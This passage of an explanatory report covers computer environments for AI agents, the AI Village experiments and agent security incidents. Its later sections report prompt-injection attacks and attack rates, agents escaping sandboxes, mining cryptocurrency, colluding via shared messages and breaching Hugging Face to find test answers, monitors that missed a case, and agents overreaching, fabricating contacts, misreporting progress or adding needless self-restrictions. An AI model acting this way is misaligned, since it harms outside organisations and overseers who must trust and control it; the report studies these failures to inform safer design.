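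With eight OSWorld desktops, memory use per desktop fell from 2,654 MiB to 837 MiB, and the system completed about three times as many environments per second. At these memory levels, 1,000 desktops would need about 0.9 TB instead of 2.8 TB.

The headline 9.2-fold reduction is for web tasks with images, not desktops. It is also doubtful, because an appendix gives a much lower starting figure for what appears to be the same test, and the reduction there is only about 1.7-fold.

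Copy-on-write disks don't solve the memory problem. In a separate comparison using eight web environments, they cut the disk space for changes by more than half, from 53 GiB to 25 GiB, but reduced the web software's memory by only 11%. Sharing the running software then cut that memory by more than three quarters.

Resetting one environment is harder when it shares programs with others, because those programs must keep running. CUA-Sandbox stops new requests from that environment, waits for old ones to finish and then switches to clean data in a single step. In 100 stress tests, this never mixed old and new data, while switching without waiting mixed them every time.

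Agents scored higher with CUA-Sandbox than with Docker in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and one model's OSWorld score was ten points higher. Yan and colleagues take these results as evidence that sharing doesn't harm performance, but if the two systems were equivalent, some scores should have been lower with CUA-Sandbox. Perhaps the faster system caused fewer time-outs. The design looks useful for training, but it is a poor way to separate customers because it relies on somebody identifying everything the agents can change.

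### Alibaba's training fleets

*Qwen-CUA* describes a much larger installation in Alibaba's cloud, with access to nearly 100,000 virtual processor cores and capacity for tens of thousands of desktops. A training run kept up to 2,000 environments active, which would have needed 8,000 cores if each environment had four, like OSWorld's virtual machine.

For each model update, *Qwen-CUA* gathered 16 usable attempts at each of 128 tasks, or 2,048 in total, with up to 100 turns per attempt. Before each attempt, the system restored the task's snapshot on a worker machine. Afterwards, a program checked the result and the system reset the worker. A full run of 1,000 updates took about five days, or roughly 280 usable attempts a minute. OSGym's rate of 1,420 a minute is higher mainly because it counts short attempts, leaves out set-up and involved no training between attempts.

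Besides the desktops, another large expense was the run's 512 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, half used to train the model and half to run it. A slow desktop can leave some of these GPUs idle, so faster resets may save more on GPUs than on the desktops.

Copying doesn't help with every kind of machine. The team tested the model on macOS using 30 physical Mac minis. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, by another Alibaba team (MAI-UI Team, 2026), describes running about 10,000 simulated environments at once. That team also used more than 100 real phones, because agents that did well in simulation often failed on actual devices.

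### Full Linux only when the agent needs it

The internet company Cloudflare thinks even containers use too much computing power to give to everyone. In *Your agent needs a computer, not a container*, Carey and Carroll argue that the world has nowhere near enough for every company to give each user's agent its own container. They expect hundreds of millions of agents to run at once, and later billions.

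Their alternative runs each agent's harness in an isolate, a compartment inside a program that runs JavaScript. Thousands of isolates can share that program, so none needs its own operating system. The harness keeps the agent's files in a small database. For simple jobs, such as editing text or managing code versions, a tool translates the agent's shell commands into JavaScript and runs them in another isolate. If the agent needs ordinary Linux programs, the system connects a container to the same files and copies any changes back. The model chooses between the isolate and the container based on a description of what each can do.

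Carey and Carroll want agents to need a container for less than 10% of their work. If 1,000 agents reached that goal and spread their demand evenly, about 100 containers would serve them. This is still only a goal, and the software is an early preview. They report that leading models choose well, but give no success rates.

Cloudflare sells isolates, and it gives no calculation to support its claim about a world shortage. A rough calculation partly supports the claim. With 691 GB of usable memory per server, a billion light containers of 10 MB each would fit on about 14,500 servers, which a large cloud company could afford. A billion desktop containers of 0.6 GB each would need nearly 870,000 servers, and a billion virtual machines of 3.8 GB each would need 5.5 million. The claim is therefore much stronger for desktops than for the smallest containers, although a container needs far more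 than 10 MB while it builds software.

An isolate can't run a Windows accounting program or open the voice-memo app. But lending out the expensive machine only when the agent needs it also works for desktops, and Microsoft's shared pools of Cloud PCs already do this.

### Disposable and lasting machines

A disposable machine starts clean and is deleted after the task. This makes tests repeatable and removes any damage the agent did to the machine. But the agent has to install its tools and log in again for each task, unless the starting snapshot already includes the tools and logins.

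A persistent machine keeps the agent's programs, logins and half-finished work. Cua rented out Windows machines of this kind before it closed its cloud service. Files, installed software and browser profiles stayed in place while a machine was off, and customers paid only for the time it ran. The smallest had a 128 GB disk, so 1,000 of them would have had 128 TB in total.

Old files and settings accumulate on a machine that is kept for a long time, and a mistake from last month can cause a failure today. Somebody also has to update the machine and back it up. Copy-on-write saves less storage over time, because each update adds to the machine's own layer. If the provider changes the shared base, existing layers may no longer work with it, so the provider has to keep the old base too. Servers that run disposable machines can also deteriorate. OSGym can restart idle servers every 48 hours because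 constant use gradually slows their file system.

A lasting machine in the cloud is also lost if the service closes. Cua gave no reason in its notice of the October closure. Its customers needed a new supplier and the recipe for building their machines, and those with lasting machines also had to move whatever the agents had stored there.

Many jobs need to keep their files between sessions but don't need to keep the same machine. The voice-memo company could keep its source code, test recordings and the agent's notes in separate storage, and start each test from a snapshot with the tools already installed. Keeping the same machine makes more sense for an agent that answers the company's email every day, because the agent would otherwise have to log in to the same accounts each morning.

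## What stopped agents that were given a computer and an open goal?

In training, a program checks whether an agent has finished its task, and the websites are often copies that let the agent in without any checks. An agent with an open goal, such as raising money for charity, has to use the real internet and work out for itself what counts as progress. The AI Village, run in public by a research group called AI Digest, has tested agents on such goals every weekday since April 2025.

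### A Linux computer and a Google account

Each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access and may install any program. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the organisers also give each agent a Google Workspace account with email, a GitHub account for storing code, and access to a shared chat. The agent can use its Google account to join many other websites through "Sign in with Google". After every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write notes on what to remember, then starts a new session with those notes.

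This covers the screen, pointer, keyboard, network, accounts, storage and administrator rights on the parity checklist. One early exception was DeepSeek-V3.2, which can't process images. It works through typed commands and sometimes asks other agents to operate graphical programs for it.

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that 19 models worked on 16 goals from April to December 2025. It gives a range of 20 to 80 hours per goal, but AI Digest's timeline lists several at 15 hours. The table uses the timeline's figures.

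| Goal in 2025 | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | 66 | $1,984 |
| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people | 48 | 23 people came to a park in San Francisco |
| Compete to sell merchandise | 31 | About $200 in sales; the best store made $126 profit |
| Design a benchmark and take it | 79 | One agent claimed over 50 completed tests but had done only a fraction |
| Run an experiment on people | 36 | 39 of 126 planned responses, and no control condition |
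| Reduce global poverty | 46 | A website for checking benefits, with no known effect |

Human viewers could write in the chat during the first months and helped with the fundraising and the event. Later achievements were almost fully autonomous. In November 2025, the agents started newsletters on Substack, and the most popular gained 98 subscribers in a week. But many of the agents' readers and customers already followed the Village, so an unknown agent would probably have attracted fewer.

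### Two weeks of misclicks

During the merchandise competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product, which Tekofsky attributes to repeated misclicks. The agent concluded that it was trapped and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help".

Gemini's notes prolonged the problem. When a click misses a button, nothing happens, just as when the button is broken. Gemini recorded its missed clicks as system errors, so it began later sessions expecting more of them. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes the general weakness that an agent condensing its notes can keep a conclusion but lose the uncertainty attached to it.

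Even a low error rate would supply plenty of apparent faults. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* gives the agent's average as 176 computer actions an hour. If 2% of them missed, it would see three or four faults an hour, and more than half of its 40-action sessions would contain at least one:

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55

In June 2026, the same agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was writing that an adversary was blocking its network. The organisers asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes the two simple tests the agents suggested: fetching a web page from the command line and simulating the installation of a program. Both worked, and Gemini withdrew its theory the same afternoon. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* found the correction still in its notes a week later, but by then Gemini was blaming bugs instead and was no better at its tasks.

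Misclicks explain only some of this agent's problems. In 2025 the organisers both talked to it and repaired its computer, and in 2026 its command line broke and its graphical screen went black. Some of its complaints were right, but it blamed the tools before checking them.

### More output in 2026, but few readers

Newer models get more done. Tekofsky found that Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finishing 15 chess matches to Sonnet's eight. Gemini 3 Pro also kept going after setbacks that had stopped its predecessor. By August 2026 the Village had grown to 27 agents.

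In June 2026, a group of the strongest agents were given the goal of reducing global suffering. They put a first-aid website online within eleven minutes and expanded it to 14 topics over the week. When an organiser asked whether their approach was working, every agent replied that its measured reach was about zero, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026).

The 2026 fundraiser brought in $510, about a quarter of the previous year's total. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience. Viewers could no longer write in the chat, an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty, and the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

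A park clean-up in February went better. The agents recruited 13 volunteers, but their documents gave an address three miles from the right park until one of them noticed. A volunteer they had inspired cleaned a different park, in Philadelphia, before the event. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* adds that nobody answered the agents' formal requests for human helpers.

Some limits now come from the organisers or from the models themselves. In December 2025, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, and some recipients complained. The organisers now require agents to get approval before contacting a stranger. Newer models can restrict themselves further. AI Village reported in August that GPT-5.6 Luna had filled its notes with rules against messaging anyone, although its goal was to contact other agents.

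### Sorting the failures by cause

An agent can fail because its computer lacks something it needs, because the model makes a mistake, or because someone outside refuses to deal with the agent. The best evidence of the cause comes from cases where someone changed one thing and the problem disappeared.

| What went wrong | Most likely cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A form's link worked only for the agent that made it | The model shared the wrong link | High: a person pasted the right one and it opened for everyone |
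| Several agents couldn't type in the form | The machine's version of Firefox | Fairly high: an agent with another version could type |
| Gemini reported a blocked network | The model misjudged its surroundings | High: the network tests succeeded |
| Gemini couldn't list a product | Mostly misclicks | Medium: its computer also needed repairs |
| Agents couldn't upload code in June 2026 | GitHub suspended their organisation | High for the cause of the stoppage; the reason for the suspension is unknown |
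| The experiment got 39 responses | CAPTCHAs, website errors and weak recruitment | Low for the share of each |
| The second fundraiser earned less | A smaller human audience | Low: several things changed at once |

The form in the first two rows caused trouble for days. AI Digest's *Holiday* reports that the agents first suspected Google's servers, then hit a real browser fault as soon as the link worked. Repeating a test can expose a false alarm. When the agents retested the faults they had reported in September 2025, they could not reproduce 48% of them. The other 52% may still include agent errors, since an agent can make the same mistake twice.

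Some mistakes had nothing to do with the screen, and a better computer would not have prevented them. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents spent more than eight hours on it. During the poverty project, Heifer International sent a polite refusal, probably an automatic one. The agents treated it as evidence of interest and later claimed in emails that the charity's staff were using the agents' website to check more than 100 million people.

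The harness was probably not a major cause, at least for one model. Binksmith's team ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 for four months in a harness based on Anthropic's Claude Code and saw no large difference. But most models have only one copy in the Village, with one set of notes, so it is hard to tell a model's habits from the effects of its history. A language model writes many of AI Digest's summaries, which AI Digest warns may contain errors.

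Most of the well-documented failures came from model mistakes, and few from missing equipment. However, the Village's organisers set mostly web-based goals, which rarely require a microphone or a second operating system. They also supplied the Google and GitHub accounts, so getting started was easier for the Village's agents than it would be for an agent without accounts. In *I'm an AI agent trying to earn $100 in Bitcoin*, an agent called Colony-0 reports that only five of more than 20 platforms let it in, though this tally is anecdotal because it comes from the agent's own account of itself.

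### Websites that try to exclude machines

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters or choosing the pictures with traffic lights. Yahoo adopted an early version to stop programs from opening email accounts in bulk, according to IBM's *What is CAPTCHA?* Attackers then used completed tests to build programs that could pass them, and the test makers responded with harder tests.

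CAPTCHAs still matter, although current models can solve many picture puzzles. hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, says they remain effective. It also asked AI agents to carry out 20 common kinds of abuse, such as opening multiple accounts and testing stolen cards, and the agents attempted nearly every request. hCaptcha has a commercial interest in this result, but the finding shows why a website might turn away even an agent whose owner is honest.

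Many checks now happen in the background. Google Cloud says its Fraud Defense service replaces most puzzles with silent checks and follows a visitor from registration to payment. Such checks can use the network address, the browser and the account's past behaviour. An agent that solves a puzzle correctly may still do badly on all three, because it uses a data centre's address, a fresh browser and a new account.

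A check can also depend on a particular device. *Google Is Silently Sabotaging Custom ROMs* (Fisher, 2026) reports that Google's new reCAPTCHA can require Google Play Services, the Google software on most Android phones. Fisher objects that this shuts out people who have removed Google's software from their phones. The requirement would also stop an agent that has only a Linux computer.

### Opening an account for the voice-memo app

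Suppose the voice-memo company asks its agent to open an Apple developer account and publish the finished app. Apple charges $99 a year, requires two-factor authentication and verifies the applicant's identity. The agent can fill in the form, but it needs a person or company for several of the steps.

| Step | What the agent needs | Can equipment supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm an email address | A mailbox | Yes |
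| Confirm a phone number | A number that receives texts | Partly: some services reject internet phone numbers |
| Prove legal identity | A person's or company's documents | No |
| Enter a second login code | A secret or a trusted device | Sometimes |
| Pay the fee | A card and its owner's authority | Partly: the bank may ask the owner to approve |
| Accept the contract | Authority to bind the company | No |

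Some second factors suit an agent better than others. With an authenticator app, the website shares a secret once, and the app combines it with the time to calculate a new six-digit code every 30 seconds. An agent that stores the secret can do the same calculation, but if the password is on the same machine, an intruder gets both. The agent needs an employee's help if the code is sent to the employee's phone or if somebody has to touch a security key.

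Tekofsky reports that o3 also made up resources in the Village, including a phone and a budget. An agent that does this may plan around a payment it cannot make, so its instructions should state which phone numbers and payment cards it has.

Agents sometimes lost access to accounts they already had. Reddit suspended the o1 agent's account during the first fundraiser, and the team had lost the use of both its Twitter accounts by the last day. GitHub's suspension in June 2026 was worse because it covered the whole organisation, so all the agents lost the ability to publish at once and had to hold back 17 sets of changes. Using a single Google account to join many services creates the same risk.

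Such refusals limit how closely an agent can match a person, even on a perfectly equipped machine, because a website can respond differently to the same click depending on the visitor. To help find the cause, a person can try the same task on the agent's machine. If the website blocks the person too, the likely problem is the machine's address, its browser or the account. If the person gets through, the agent either made a mistake or behaved in a way the website detected as automated.

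### Identities that agents can show

One response is to let an agent identify itself instead of passing as a person, most simply with a visible label. In 2026, for example, a Village agent posted its fundraising updates on the Effective Altruism Forum as "Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot)".

A label is easy to copy, so engineers are working on identities that websites can verify. harsehaj's *The evolution of CAPTCHAs* presents one, Web Bot Auth, alongside a commercial service from Browserbase. The agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs its web requests with the matching private key. The website checks the signature to identify the operator. It can then admit the agent without a puzzle, limit it or turn it away.

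A valid signature does not prove that the agent's user approved a particular purchase. AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, has a working group on identities that agents can use across websites and on how a person passes permissions to an agent. Agent Community applied in August for a new internet domain, .agent, as it reports in *Trust, Standards, and the New Frontier* (2026). An address ending in .agent could help people recognise an agent, but a website's operator would still need to decide whether to trust it.

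Even a trusted agent can do harm if somebody takes it over. Google Cloud therefore checks an agent's actions continuously as well as its identity. An agent with valid credentials may lose access halfway through a job if its behaviour looks suspicious.

Identification also makes agents easier to exclude. In July 2026, members of the code-hosting association Codeberg voted 358 to 144 to restrict projects built almost entirely by AI agents, according to HostZealot's *Codeberg Closes the Gate on AI Built Repositories* (2026). The programmer Ronacher objected that the rules should target spam and heavy resource use if those are the problem. Codeberg's rule applies regardless of how useful a project is, so better credentials would not help an agent there.

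The problem is much smaller for work inside one company, because the company can give the agent a staff account and configure its own systems to accept it, as AWS and Microsoft already allow. It cannot make outside companies such as Apple or Reddit accept the agent.

### Handing over for one step

When a website insists on a person, the agent can hand over the screen. OpenAI's Operator did this in January 2025 by asking the user to take over the browser for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. A typical handover has five steps:

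1. The agent recognises that it can't or shouldn't continue, and the harness stops sending it screenshots.
2. The harness notifies a person and says what is needed.
3. The person opens the agent's screen remotely and completes the step.
4. The person returns control.
5. The harness takes a new screenshot, and the agent continues from there.

Pausing screenshots keeps the person's password out of the model's input. The browser stays logged in afterward, so the agent can use the account.

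Handovers take far less time if the machine keeps its logins. Suppose an agent does 20 jobs a day on one website and each login takes a person two minutes. If the machine resets after every job, the person spends 40 minutes a day logging in. If the machine keeps its logins and the website requires a new one once a month, the person spends two minutes a month.

The harness also has to stop the agent from typing while the person is in control. This problem arose in the Village when agents used remote access to help Gemini. Several typed into the same terminal at once and garbled the commands, until one proposed that a single agent do all the typing.

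A handover also requires someone to be available. In August 2025, the Village gave its agents a tool for asking people to do things in the physical world, and Gemini soon received the photograph it requested. Six months later, nobody responded to the requests for help with the park. The voice-memo company should name an employee to answer the agent's requests about the developer account, because Apple's login codes expire within minutes.

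## What can go wrong when an agent has a whole computer?

Once an employee has entered Apple's login code, the voice-memo company's agent can publish the app from its own machine. It can also publish a broken version or remove the app from sale. AMD advises owners to run an autonomous agent on a separate, clean computer, which keeps the agent away from their files and saved passwords. But a separate computer doesn't limit what the agent can do through the developer account, or which other machines it can reach over the network.

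If an agent runs a command that deletes every file it can find on an employee's laptop, it could destroy years of work. On a separate machine, the company loses only what the agent kept there and can restore a snapshot. But if the agent is logged in to the company's cloud storage, it can delete the files there from either machine. The possible damage also depends on what the machine can reach over the network. A spare PC in the office can often reach file servers and internal websites that trust any computer in the building, while a rented machine in a data centre can reach them only if somebody sets up a connection.

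### The risk that each grant adds

An agent that uses a screen can read everything on it, including what the task doesn't require. If a login code or a preview of a private email pops up, it usually goes to the model developer's servers with the next screenshot. On a separate machine, such pop-ups can come only from the agent's own programs and accounts. Strangers can also reach the agent through the screen, because advertisements, shared documents and pictures can contain words that the model reads.

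Commands are often harder to undo than clicks. Deleting a file by clicking usually moves it to a recycle bin. The standard delete command on Linux removes files immediately, and can remove thousands of them without a confirmation prompt.

A real microphone in an office, unlike a virtual one, picks up colleagues who don't know an agent is listening. A real camera may show a whiteboard or letters on a desk. If the agent saves transcripts, it builds a searchable record of what people said.

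USB passthrough gives the agent the whole device. An agent that needs one recording from a USB stick can read or erase everything else on the stick, and an infected stick can bring harmful software into the machine. An employee's own iPhone would be a poor choice for testing the voice-memo app, because it holds messages, photos and login codes.

A fault in a GPU's complicated driver may let a program escape its sandbox. A GPU's computing power is also worth stealing. Assuming each GPU rents for $3 an hour, a server with eight of them costs $576 a day, and the owner has to pay for any time someone else secretly uses it.

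An agent with administrator rights can install the software it needs, but it can also switch off the firewall, the security software and the activity log on its own machine. Anyone who takes control of the agent gets the same rights. Restrictions that the hypervisor or the company's network enforces from outside the machine still apply.

When an agent has lasting storage, a harmful instruction saved in its notes can return every morning, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's false theories did in the AI Village. Saved logins are also a risk, because an intruder who gets into the machine can use the agent's accounts without knowing the passwords.

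Internet access makes most of these risks worse because data can leave the machine and strangers' text can enter it. An agent can ruin its own machine and any attached device while offline, but with internet access it can also harm people who don't know it exists.

### An instruction hidden in an email

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where an agent will read it and take it for an instruction. Suppose the voice-memo company's agent sorts customers' emails. An attacker sends an email with a question about a refund and, in white text on a white background, an instruction to forward the last month of messages to an outside address. An employee who opens the email sees only the refund question. The model also receives the hidden instruction, in the same input as the employee's instructions, and has to work out which to follow. If it gets this wrong, it forwards the messages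 using the mailbox access it already has, and its report to the employee may mention only the refund.

A separate machine doesn't stop this attack, because the messages are in the mailbox and the agent needs the mailbox for its job. Anthropic uses a similar example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user.

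The card includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark's 1,804 attacks come from public competitions and had worked on several models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in the stated number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
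| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer | Not listed | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | Not listed | 24–53% |

Even the lowest rate adds up. Fable 5.1 gave in to five of 7,124 attempts, or about 0.07%. If an agent met 1,000 attacks of this quality, the chance that at least one worked would be about 50%:

1 − (1 − 5/7,124)^1,000 ≈ 0.50

Attackers succeeded most often when the agent worked through a graphical interface. After 15 attempts, they succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it used a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. The gap was wider for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February had resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the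 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 attempts. The success rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, which suggests that the model was safe in some situations and easy to fool in others. An average rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in one particular job, such as sorting the company's email.

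These rates also depend on the attacks in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* puts Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark at 2.0%, less than half the 4.8% in the September card. By September, Anthropic was reporting on nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The Decoder also reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. The September card notes, however, that its browser attacks, which testers developed against Opus 4.7, still work on newer models without additional safeguards.

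Real attackers can change an attack that fails. To imitate this, Gray Swan trained an attacking program against earlier Claude models and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. A detector for injected instructions cut the success rate to 2.05% and the number of scenarios with a successful attack to 18.

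The ranking of the models also changed. Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 on the fixed benchmark but much better against the trained attacker, which succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 did even better, with the attacker succeeding in 0.3% of attempts. Anthropic points out that the test favours the attacker, who in practice rarely knows the exact set-up and risks detection with each attempt. But an attacker who emails a thousand companies gets a thousand attempts while contacting each company only once.

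### ROME and the training GPUs

An agent can cause harm without any attacker. A team affiliated with Alibaba trained ROME, a model for programming agents, by reinforcement learning on software tasks run on cloud servers. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

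The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared their times with its records of the agent's actions. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent ran tools and code. In the most serious one, the agent opened a connection from its server to an outside computer, which could have let somebody control the server remotely. It also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was in the task instructions or necessary to complete the tasks.

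The mining mainly harmed the team, by taking computing power away from training, raising costs and creating legal risks. The team tightened the model's restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The team also built training tasks that contain a temptation, such as a programming job that steers the agent towards changing protected system files, and paired them with examples of safe solutions.

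The firewall's alerts match the agent's own commands, which is good evidence that the agent did the mining. Why it did so is less clear. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* cautions that ROME didn't consciously choose to mine, and describes the behaviour as a side effect of training for high scores. The team likewise calls it an "instrumental" side effect, meaning a step towards some other goal. But coins don't help an agent fix a bug, so this doesn't explain what the goal was.

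### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of secret text called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

The isolation failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents exchanged messages through shared storage, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. An internal research model did most of this, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

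The warning signs had begun two months earlier. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during training, and an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access later that month. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The staff who rebuilt it didn't know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

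*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 9–13 July. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. OpenAI also found that the agents had broken into four accounts on four other public services. Between 13 and 19 July, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police. It published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. Safeguards on other models slowed the investigation. Hugging Face first tried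 to use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack records, but they refused much of the work because it looked like hacking, so the company ran a Chinese model on its own servers.

OpenAI's explanation starts with ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among these 198. With no easy way to give up, some agents tried riskier and riskier methods. Most of them already had the flag, but after reading about ExploitGym online, they concluded that the grading program would also check how they had found it, so they carried on for days. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, and the break-in gained them nothing.

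Messages from other agents worked much like prompt injections. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face because its task didn't cover a real company. Another wrote "GO" on the shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

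OpenAI locked away the research model, paused reinforcement learning on its newest models and extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to more tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques knowing about the incident, so this is an easier test than catching a new kind of incident.

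OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions, so the company testing a voice-memo app is in much less danger than the July tests suggest. But Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions another unreleased model that left its sandbox that summer and posted to GitHub before OpenAI paused it.

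### Four Claude models on the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases from about 141,000 test runs. A later search of about 481 million records confirmed a fourth. In each case the task was to find a flag on a fictional company's machine. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

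| Model | What it did | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacked outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Unauthorised access | Anthropic found the case months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, in four runs | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records | No run stopped because the company was real |
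| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software | Fifteen real systems ran it; the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | PyPI removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Access to accounts that had nothing to do with the test | Stopped when it recognised that the target was real |

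Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests, notified the organisations and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. In July, Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations affected by the first cases, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The Mythos 5 case also shows how far an agent may go to open an account. PyPI required an email address, and the email service required a phone number. The model looked for a free number, then tried to raise money for one, including by searching for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found another way to register. Similar barriers had stopped many agents in the AI Village.

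Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had believed what they were told. In September, it judged the models more harshly, concluding that they had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had kept working on the task even when this might cause harm. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026.

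To test how much this belief mattered, Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through the run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt that the internet was real. The same kind of experiment also makes the internal research model look less careful, because it continued the attack in most of its restarted runs.

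In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that they were in a simulation. The 30% rate could therefore overstate the danger on the real internet, or it could reflect the same habit of finding a reason to continue.

One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

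Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything and more safeguards apply. That is reasonable for the four cases, but ROME was doing ordinary programming tasks. A correct network setting wouldn't prevent every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

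All of these agents worked on their own machines, which kept people's personal files safe. They still did damage at Hugging Face, at companies that happened to be online and on the developers' own servers.

### OpenAI's test of staying within scope

OpenAI has since built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible ExploitGym task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did in 0%.

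Sol's high figure makes Astra's low one more convincing. Sol took part in the July incident, so the test evidently reproduces some of what went wrong, and Astra, a newer model, behaves very differently under the same pressure. In another OpenAI test, Astra never tried to get around a refusal by the program that reviews an agent's actions, even when the task was otherwise impossible and the reviewer was easy to evade.

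A model can score 0% on a test and still go out of bounds occasionally. If a test has 300 independent runs, for example, a model that goes out of bounds 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of scoring 0%, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. OpenAI also designed the test after the incident, while it was training its models against the same kinds of behaviour. The test is weaker evidence of how agents will behave in situations that nobody has thought of yet, or when they have a microphone, a customer database or a company's bank login.

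On a broader set of computer tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke misbehaviour, Astra's rate was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for Sol and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. With the automatic reviewer, the rates fell to 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol. Ordinary office work should have a lower failure rate than these tasks, but an agent that works all day has many more chances to fail.

It may be harder to tell why Astra behaves well. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's when tests asked the models to evade monitoring, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. If a model behaved better because it recognised a test, its reasoning might not show this. Astra is also the better attacker, solving 42.4% of ExploitGym's tasks compared with Sol's 30.3%, so a rare lapse could do more damage.

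## How much access should an agent get, and who should control it?

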